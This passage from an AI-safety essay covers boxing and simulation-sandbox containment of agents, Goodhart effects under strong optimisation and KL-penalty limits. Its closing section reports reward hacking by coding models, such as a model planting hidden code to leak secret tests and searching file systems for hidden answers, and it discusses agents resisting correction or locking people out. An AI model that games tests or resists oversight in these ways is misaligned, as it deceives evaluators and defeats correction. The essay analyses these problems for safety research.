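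Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent prefer models that use little memory during an episode. A model can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens, then compute what happened there once memory is unlimited. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate those events during the episode, which takes more memory. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting weight by β, a number below 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra units divide the weight by 1,024.

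They then prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every highly accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, they report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those in larger environments used more memory. This supports a general link between environment size and memory, but hardly shows that no harmful model could need as little memory as the true one.

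The more serious qualification is that the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI eventually becomes harmless, with no bound on when, so a capable BoMAI could act on a harmful model in its early episodes. In some episodes a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions, and Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much mentoring it needs before it earns as much reward as the mentor. That limit is looser when the true model starts with a smaller weight, so a harsher memory penalty may prolong the mentoring. BoMAI is also far too demanding for any real computer to run, as its designers acknowledge, because it has to simulate the entire world many times over.

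### Simboxes

Jake Cannell's simbox, short for simulation sandbox, keeps agents inside a simulation by hiding from them that anything else exists. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he proposes raising agents in virtual worlds to see which designs become both intelligent and altruistic. Cannell wants the agents to care about any other agents they meet, not only virtual ones, so that a successful design can later be trusted to care about people.

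The agents would spend their whole lives in fantasy worlds without computers, and would have no words for computation or simulation. Magic would replace technology, so observers could see what an agent does after discovering something like a nuclear weapon. Usually, only a score would leave the simulation. Cannell thinks escape is unlikely because ability depends on knowledge. He suggests that Einstein, raised in a village in 400 BCE, would at best have become a Plato, and more likely a farmer.

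Cannell worries more about religion. An agent that expects a judge to reward kindness in an afterlife has a selfish reason to be kind, so its behaviour reveals little about its values. He would give the agents no such belief, or a religion whose rules have nothing to do with altruism. Habdank plans the opposite, teaching AI systems that a higher being is watching them. Cannell's approach is better for a test, though not necessarily for getting good behaviour.

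The main practical obstacle is keeping the agent from knowing that it is in a simulation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of references to computers and simulations, and current ones sometimes notice when they are being tested. Cannell accepts that a superhuman agent aware of the simulation could be hard to contain and would spoil the test, and he advises against trying to contain one. A simbox therefore needs agents that have learned everything inside it, which rules out training on human writing, the easiest known way to give them general ability.

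A *Blog post review* of Cannell's proposal doubts that limited computing power will keep agents weak, since a skilled programmer may fit much more intelligence into the same hardware. It favors limiting how fast the agents learn instead. Another commenter sees a trade-off between making the simulation realistic enough to reveal an agent's values and ensuring that the agent can't escape. This trade-off also affects what the test can show, because an agent that is kind to villagers in a world of magic may not be kind to people who look nothing like the villagers.

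### Whether an agent content with illusions is harmless

Containing a dangerous agent would be much simpler if it built its own virtual world and stayed there. One writer proposed in 2026 that designers should treat wireheading as a form of containment. The writer argued that the real world is slow and unreliable, so any capable agent that examines itself will notice that an internal simulation supplies utility faster. Designers wouldn't need to set a trap, which the agent might recognise. If the agent could also obtain all its future utility at once, it would stop making plans, including plans to protect itself.

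The first step of this argument holds only for agents that value what happens in the simulation, and an agent with an anchored utility function doesn't. Simple learners may still wirehead by accident. Tomasik gives the example of a light-seeking robot that presses against a bulb forever.

Tomasik also thinks simple learners are too limited to cause human extinction, whereas agents that pursue goals in the outside world might take control of the Earth's resources. If he is right, the agents most likely to get stuck in an illusion are harmless mainly because they are weak, and the illusion adds little safety. The agents people would most want to contain are the least likely to wirehead, because they can see that it would defeat their current goals. Tomasik isn't certain of this, and says he has heard of actual AI systems that wireheaded themselves.

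Ring and Orseau's result about survival suggests that a capable agent that wireheads would still defend its signal, but this depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the greenhouse agent plays itself a recording worth 1 a turn, and each turn there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off for good. By giving up the recording for ten turns, it could lock everyone out of the building and remove the danger.

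| Discount factor | Enjoy the recording | Lock the building first |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 50.3 | **81.8** |
| 0.5 | **1.98** | 0.002 |

The patient agent locks people out, while the impatient one stays with its recording only because it cares little about the future. Cohen and colleagues give their agent this property on purpose. The 2026 proposal concedes that an agent merely stuck in a state of high reward would have something valuable to defend. It therefore needs an agent that can't represent a next moment at all, and no current hardware works that way.

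Designers could instead give an agent something it wants that is easy to provide, so that the agent doesn't need to fight for it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* raises the main difficulty, which is that if the AI also wants to disempower its developers, satisfying its other preferences leaves it free to concentrate on that. An endless supply of virtual plants would pacify an agent that wanted nothing else, but if the agent also wanted a little of our world, it could put all its effort into getting it.

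### Getting useful work out

An agent that cares only about W is useful only if people can learn from what it does there. Armstrong suggests giving it a model of a protein and a library of possible drugs, and asking which drugs would bind to it. Some of the agent's answers will exploit mistakes in the model, but chemists can test the best 1,000 candidates and may find one that works. If every candidate fails, they learn that the model is bad. He describes this as testing models to destruction.

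In a simpler case, the designers build a virtual greenhouse and ask the agent for a watering schedule. The agent proposes constant mist, under which 95 of 100 virtual seedlings live. In the real greenhouse, the mist encourages fungus, which the simulation doesn't include, and all but 20 seedlings die. The agent did well in W without deceiving anyone, but its plan only works where there is no fungus. If the gardener tries the schedule on ten seedlings first, she loses at most those ten.

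Other mistakes appear too late for a trial to catch. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent must cure flu in a detailed biological model. It designs a virus that makes people nearly immune to flu and passes the tests, but a few years later the virus kills everyone who caught it, which also ends the flu. He recommends checking directly for outcomes such as death, and making the virtual world very different from the real one, which makes this kind of hidden flaw less likely.

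Making a virtual world less like the actual one also reduces what people can learn from it. An engineer relies on many constraints that she couldn't easily list, and a simple virtual world will leave most of them out. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* notes that altering the technology in a simulation too much makes its inhabitants less useful for developing real technology. It suggests having one community study brains in a world where computers lag far behind, and another study computers in a world where brains are far more powerful. Each community could then produce usable research without having everything it needed to understand its own situation.

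Restricting the form of the answer can also limit manipulation. Choosing one item from a list of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits, which leaves almost no room for a manipulative message, whereas a page of explanation conveys thousands. But people often need an explanation to check a result. Because BoMAI's operator rewards whatever seems convincing, Cohen and colleagues suggest using one episode to get a proposal and the next to get the best argument against it, so that operators become better judges over time. They regard a deceptive answer as a fault that people can fix by tinkering, because BoMAI has no plans for the outside world. That holds if the operators find the error before they act on the answer, but a faulty vaccine, for example, does the same damage whatever the goals of the agent that designed it.

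People can also restore the link to our world without noticing. If they reward the agent whenever they like its output, its score depends on them again, and the simulation becomes another way for it to influence them. It is safer to define the score within W before the run begins, so that people's opinions of the output don't affect it. Even then, if developers run a hundred versions of the agent and keep the one whose plans they find most persuasive, they are selecting for persuasiveness, although none of the versions cares what anyone thinks.

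## What strong optimisation does to an anchored utility

When an agent compares a million plans and carries out the one it rates highest, it selects for plans it has overrated as well as for good ones. An anchored utility function gives the agent no reason to want to overrate a plan, but the agent can still do so by mistake, and comparing more plans turns up bigger mistakes.

### The best-looking of many plans

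Suppose an agent's estimate of each plan is the plan's true value plus an error. The true values follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and so do the errors, independently of the true values. The agent estimates a number of plans and picks the one with the highest estimate. These are the average results:

| Plans compared | Estimate for the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan | True value of the best plan available |
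|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of an estimate's excess over the mean is true value and half is error. A plan chosen from a million is still about three times as far above the mean as one chosen from ten, but it also falls short of its estimate by about three times as much. Suppose watering schedules keep 60 seedlings alive on average, and both the schedules and the agent's forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 5. If the agent picks the best-looking of a million schedules, it will expect about 94 seedlings to live, but on average only about 77 will.

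Larger errors make the search less useful. With a standard deviation of 3 for the errors and 1 for the true values, only a tenth of a high estimate is true value, and the plan chosen from a million is worth 1.5 instead of 3.4.

An agent that knows how large its errors tend to be can allow for them. In the table's example it would halve every estimate, which makes its expectations realistic but doesn't change its choice. The choice can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange plan has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. Dividing each estimate by 1 plus its error variance gives 1.6 for the familiar plan and 0.6 for the strange one.

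This correction works for errors about what a plan will do, but not for errors in the utility function, because the agent doesn't regard U₀ as an estimate of anything. If today's definition counts weeds as plants, an agent that fills the greenhouse with weeds gets exactly the utility it expected.

### Errors with heavy tails

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. If the measure's errors are normally distributed, the effect is mild, because a harder search still finds better plans. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with some other error distributions, a harder search can end up achieving nothing.

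Let V be a plan's true value, X the error in its score, and t the lowest score the agent will accept. Under certain conditions,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so the plans that pass a very demanding test are on average no better than plans picked at random. V and X must be independent, and V must have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which means roughly that when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it. Extreme true values must also be rarer than extreme errors by more than a factor of t. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum post with a version of the proof, explains the result in terms of selection pressure. If large errors are easier to find than large true values, all the pressure goes into finding errors.

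Suppose true values are standard normal, but an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. A plan could score above 10 because its true value exceeds 10, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²³, or because its error exceeds 10, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Nearly every plan that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary plan with a large error.

| Lowest acceptable score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
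|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, selection helps at first, but too much of it undoes the benefit. The agent can't tell from the scores when it has gone too far, because they keep rising.

Bounding the utility function rules out the worst of this. The greenhouse has 100 pots, so a count of its plants can't be wrong by more than 100. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bound prevents the catastrophe, but they warn that it can itself be a mistake. A stock-trading agent with bounded rewards, for example, would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. In the greenhouse the bound does no harm, but weeds in every pot would still score 100.

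Thin-tailed errors can also make a search fail if they depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the errors average zero for plans of every quality, but only mediocre plans, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error. Those errors are normal with a variance of 4, so the highest scores all belong to mediocre plans. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true value as the search becomes more demanding, but the correct limit is 1, the top of the mediocre range, because a slightly better plan needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. A very demanding search still never reaches the excellent plans.

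Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine this kind of dependence more generally. If the goal and the error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for large t the average value of the goal is about

t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps this positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If the error's standard deviation is twice the goal's and their correlation is −0.75, then a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, and each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point.

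Their other example combines a thin-tailed goal that averages 1 with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. In one version, the goal averages 0.0001 among plans that score over 100. Surprisingly, a somewhat heavier tail does less harm, and the average is then 0.001. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls such cases "strong" because further optimisation does harm. In "weak" cases further optimisation becomes useless, and in "benign" cases it still helps.

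In practice, the error may often be larger for plans that achieve less of the goal. A plan can look better because it puts effort into something the agent misjudges, and that effort isn't available for the plants.

### Worlds that pass inspection

Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* applies the same reasoning to choosing a whole future. He imagines a malicious AI that can only propose future worlds for people to inspect, along with honest instructions for creating them. It would design a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details people can't check, because a universe is much more complicated than their methods of inspecting it.

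The argument doesn't depend on the AI, because if siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will find them without anyone having designed them. Armstrong argues that the highest-ranked worlds will be what he calls marketing worlds, which needn't hide anything evil but in which everything contributes to passing the inspection. This is his answer to the objection that good worlds should outnumber siren worlds because it is easier for a world to be good than to fake it. He compares a population of independently happy people with a population of puppets that can display any sign of happiness. The puppets will score higher on any test that an outside observer can apply, because happy people also do things that don't demonstrate their happiness.

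A commenter objected that nobody can search through possible universes. Armstrong replied that the problem also arises when an AI simulates the consequences of a decision and asks people to approve them.

An anchored utility function doesn't depend on what people see, so the puppets would not raise its score if it measures happiness correctly. But whoever writes U₀ has to describe happiness, or plants, in far fewer words than it would take to describe the world. Suppose the definition requires a plant to be alive, green, rooted and growing. A search for the highest score might fill the greenhouse with a fast-growing moss that meets each condition better than any tomato. Anchoring doesn't prevent this, because the moss is real and fits the definition.

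### What remains after simulation optimisation

One of the remedies in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) is "simulation optimisation", later called current-reward-function optimisation. It removes the agent's reason to tamper with its reward signal or reward function.

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that two problems remain. The reward function in their model takes the agent's observations as input, so the agent can still gain by corrupting them. A factory robot, for example, might stick coloured tape on its work so that the reward function scores the job as finished. The designer may also have written the wrong reward function. They cite an agent that Clark and Amodei described in 2016, which had learned to play a boat-racing game. It kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. No one had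 tampered with its reward function, so protecting that function would have preserved the mistake. A utility function over the world removes the gain from corrupting observations, but it doesn't correct a goal that the designer defined wrongly.

They also prove an inequality that connects such mistakes to the agent's behaviour. Leaving aside a rescaling of the two utility functions,

true value ≥ agent's own expected utility − misalignment

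where misalignment is the average gap between the agent's utility function and the designer's, over the histories that the agent's behaviour leads to. The size of the gap therefore depends on what the agent does. Suppose the definition counts weeds. An agent that tends its seedlings ends up with 80 plants and 2 stray weeds, so it scores 82 and the gap is 2. An agent that discovers it can sow weeds scores 100 with no plants at all, and the gap is 100. The utility function is the same in both cases, and only the search has improved.

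A separate reward predictor, which learns from people what to reward, has a related weakness. A self-improving agent will probably make itself cleverer without improving the predictor, and may learn to outsmart it. Everitt and Hutter add that an agent that protects its utility function would normally resist an upgrade to the predictor, as it resists other corrections. Anchoring therefore leaves the predictor unchanged while the agent gets better at optimising.

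### When to stop training a goal

So far we have assumed that a utility function exists before the search begins. When a machine learns its goals, training is also a search, and it favours goals that lead to high reward.

An agent that learns its goals from rewards updates both its world model and its goals. The world model should keep improving for as long as the agent runs, but the designer has to decide when the goals should stop changing. If they never stop, they come to match the reward, including its errors, while if they stop early, the agent keeps whatever rough version of the goal it had at the time.

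Suppose the greenhouse agent's rating of an activity starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the reward each time the agent tries it. Tending the seedlings earns 80 and playing the recording earns 100. The agent tries the recording once for every 20 times it tends. After 100 rounds of tending, its rating is almost 80 for tending and only 41 for the recording. If the updates stop there, the agent tends its seedlings. If they continue, the recording's rating reaches 81 after the sixteenth recording, at about 320 rounds of tending, and overtakes the rating for tending. If they stop after only one or two rounds, the agent hardly values tending.

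The designer doesn't know where these points are, and sometimes there may be no good time to stop. In this example the agent learns the right goal before the wrong one only because it rarely tries the recording. If the number on a gauge is easier to learn about than the health of a plant, the agent would value the gauge from the start, and stopping early would preserve the mistake.

Stopping early also leaves the agent open to ontological crises, because its concepts keep developing after its goals are fixed. A person who came across an unfamiliar kind of plant could consult her own reactions, but the agent would have only its old associations. The result depends too on accidents of training, such as which lessons came first, whereas designers can at least study a reward function in advance and ask what would maximise it.

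A more selective approach would let rewards change the agent's goals only under trustworthy conditions, for instance when the gardener has just counted the plants by hand. One hypothesis is that human compassion works similarly, in that people learn it in the presence of others and don't unlearn it when the others are out of sight, so they can care about someone they will never meet. The agent might also override the designer's choice by avoiding experiences that would change its goals, much as someone might refuse a first cigarette to avoid becoming a smoker.

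For a learned utility function, choosing time 0 therefore means choosing when to stop. There is a good argument that a capable machine's utility function will have to be learned. If a designer writes the function by hand and it takes observations as input, plants count only while the camera points at them, so the agent does best by keeping the camera on its seedlings. If it takes the agent's internal model as input, the designer faces Hibbard's problem of having to write it before the agent has learned that model. A function trained on examples avoids both problems, but it will misjudge some situations unlike those examples, and a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find them.

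Some people are optimistic because a learned utility function can improve through the same methods as the rest of the machine, and its makers can correct it with new examples. They also expect plans built on its errors to be incoherent, which would limit the harm a planner could do. A critic replies that an agent maximising a mistaken utility function can be perfectly coherent, and may pursue some bizarre goal with great competence. The critic is right about errors that stay the same. For example, an agent that consistently overrates weeds will grow them very efficiently. Errors that change with each round of training might make plans incoherent, but an anchored agent keeps its errors and will resist the new examples that could correct them.

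### Searching less hard

A designer who expects errors can limit how much the agent exploits them. Armstrong suggests choosing at random among worlds that people would call acceptable, which works much like quantilization. If marketing worlds are rare, the agent would then be unlikely to pick one.

He also considers searching fewer worlds. A random sample of a thousand would almost certainly include no marketing world, but it would probably include no good world either. He guesses that finding a good one would take a sample of at least a trillion. A better restriction is to consider only the worlds that could result from 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions. There are about 33 million of these, few enough to make a marketing world unlikely, and they differ in ways people think are important. The restriction fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that itself aims to pass the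 inspection.

Picking at random from the acceptable plans lowers the expected quality. In the example with normal errors, a random pick from the top 1% of a million plans has an average true value of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the top-rated plan. But if one plan in the million gets the top rating by exploiting a flaw, the agent carries it out once in 10,000 times instead of every time. Raising the standard for "acceptable" raises this risk again. Kwa and colleagues note that their model, in which the agent accepts any plan that scores above t, could describe an agent that picks acceptable actions at random, so their theorem about heavy tails applies to it too.

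Pessimism about uncertain plans penalises the plans whose scores are most likely to be wrong. If the agent subtracts one standard deviation of error from each estimate, the familiar plan described earlier scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the strange one 3 − 2 = 1. This keeps more of the benefit of searching than a random choice does. But the agent has to know where its estimates are unreliable, and it may not notice a flaw in U₀. For example, it can be certain that a pot contains a weed and that its definition counts the weed as a plant.

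### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly limit optimisation by penalising a model for behaving differently from an earlier version of itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with it. If π is the new policy, π₀ the reference policy and U the score, training aims to maximise

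E[U(π)] − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the price of departing from the reference. Impact baselines, by contrast, penalise changes to the state of the world.

The best policy under this formula takes each action with a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(U/β). Suppose a reference policy nearly always tends the seedlings, for a score of 80. One time in a thousand, it tries a new watering method that saves all 100. Equally rarely, it plants weeds that the utility function wrongly counts as 100 plants. With β at 5, the agent uses the new method about 5% of the time and plants weeds about 5% of the time. With β at 2, each rises to about 49%. Changing β can't make the discovery more likely without making the mistake more likely too, because the penalty compares only the agent's behaviour with the reference policy's, not what happens to the plants.

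Heavy-tailed errors make the penalty much weaker. Suppose that under the reference policy a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion times. A policy that raises this to once in a hundred adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 times adds as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. If the high scores are errors, these policies do no better than the reference. When the errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

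To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 strings from a language model. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found a string that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using the string 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 to gain 0.02 points. This is encouraging, though the researchers tested only two modest models and could search only a tiny part of the possible text.

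Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already observed harm from over-optimisation in 2022. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with another that stood in for human opinion. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its score from the second model eventually fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the result rests on a synthetic judge, so applying it to deployed systems requires a further inference.

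If reward models have thin-tailed errors, the fall that Gao and his co-authors found needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true value, so that answers the reward model badly overrates also tend to be bad. They admit that nobody knows why, and suggest better search might yet find heavy tails. They also cite Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that penalising differences in actions can be ineffective, and that penalising differences in the situations the agent gets into may work better. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that grew into their paper, mentions a 2025 theorem by Laidlaw that limits how far the measured reward can exceed the true one, provided the two are correlated to begin with.

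### Reward hacking in current models

Developers now train many models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. A model that passes the tests without doing the task is reward hacking. METR (2026) found so much reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's ability.

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used prohibited methods. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put hidden code in its preliminary answers, and this code revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the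 model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same software, but cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect that rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

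The gap between 11.3 and over 270 hours shows how far a measure can drift from what it is meant to measure. A developer who looked only at passed tests would have arrived at a figure more than 20 times higher than the one from METR's usual method. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model cheated much less, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. That possibility is harder to rule out when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

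Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether coding models still try to cheat when there is nothing to gain, by giving them new problems with no leaked answers to find. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. They looked for the official fix in the project's history, then in its underlying storage, and then searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui argues that this is a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak, not a sign of intelligence.

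Further training doesn't reliably remove reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid tasks in which the visible reward differs from a hidden safety goal. Without any training on the tasks, leading models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden goal, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to have a good character did not prevent reward hacking when they later underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks that could be hacked.

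Researchers can measure the separation more cleanly when they control both the measure and a stricter check. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) borrows two set-ups from a November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. One set-up describes the possible exploits in the model's instructions, and the other teaches them through invented documents during earlier training. The 2026 paper rewards four small models for passing a leaky evaluator and uses a strict evaluator only for auditing. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much of a model's apparent success comes from the leak.

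These results are good evidence that rewarding a measure can produce behaviour that raises the measured score at the expense of the task, but weaker evidence that the models value the measure. On Gui's account, a model searches for leaked answers because doing so worked in training, and it may not value test scores at all. A model could even cheat to pursue a goal in the world, if its developers release models that pass the test.

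Coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions come closer to separating the possibilities. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used such tasks, which a model can pass only by hacking or by special-casing the tests. A model that follows the instructions and fails the tests has prioritised the task over passing them. But it may have done so because it values working software, because it values its user's approval, or because it has learned a habit of following instructions, and only the first is a goal about the software itself.

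None of these experiments tested an anchored design. Nobody gave the models a utility function over states of the world or made them judge future outcomes by a standard fixed in advance. A fair test would need an agent with such a function, a known flaw in the function, and a search that the experimenters could strengthen step by step. They could then measure how much search it takes before the agent exploits the flaw, for example by planting weeds instead of tending tomatoes.
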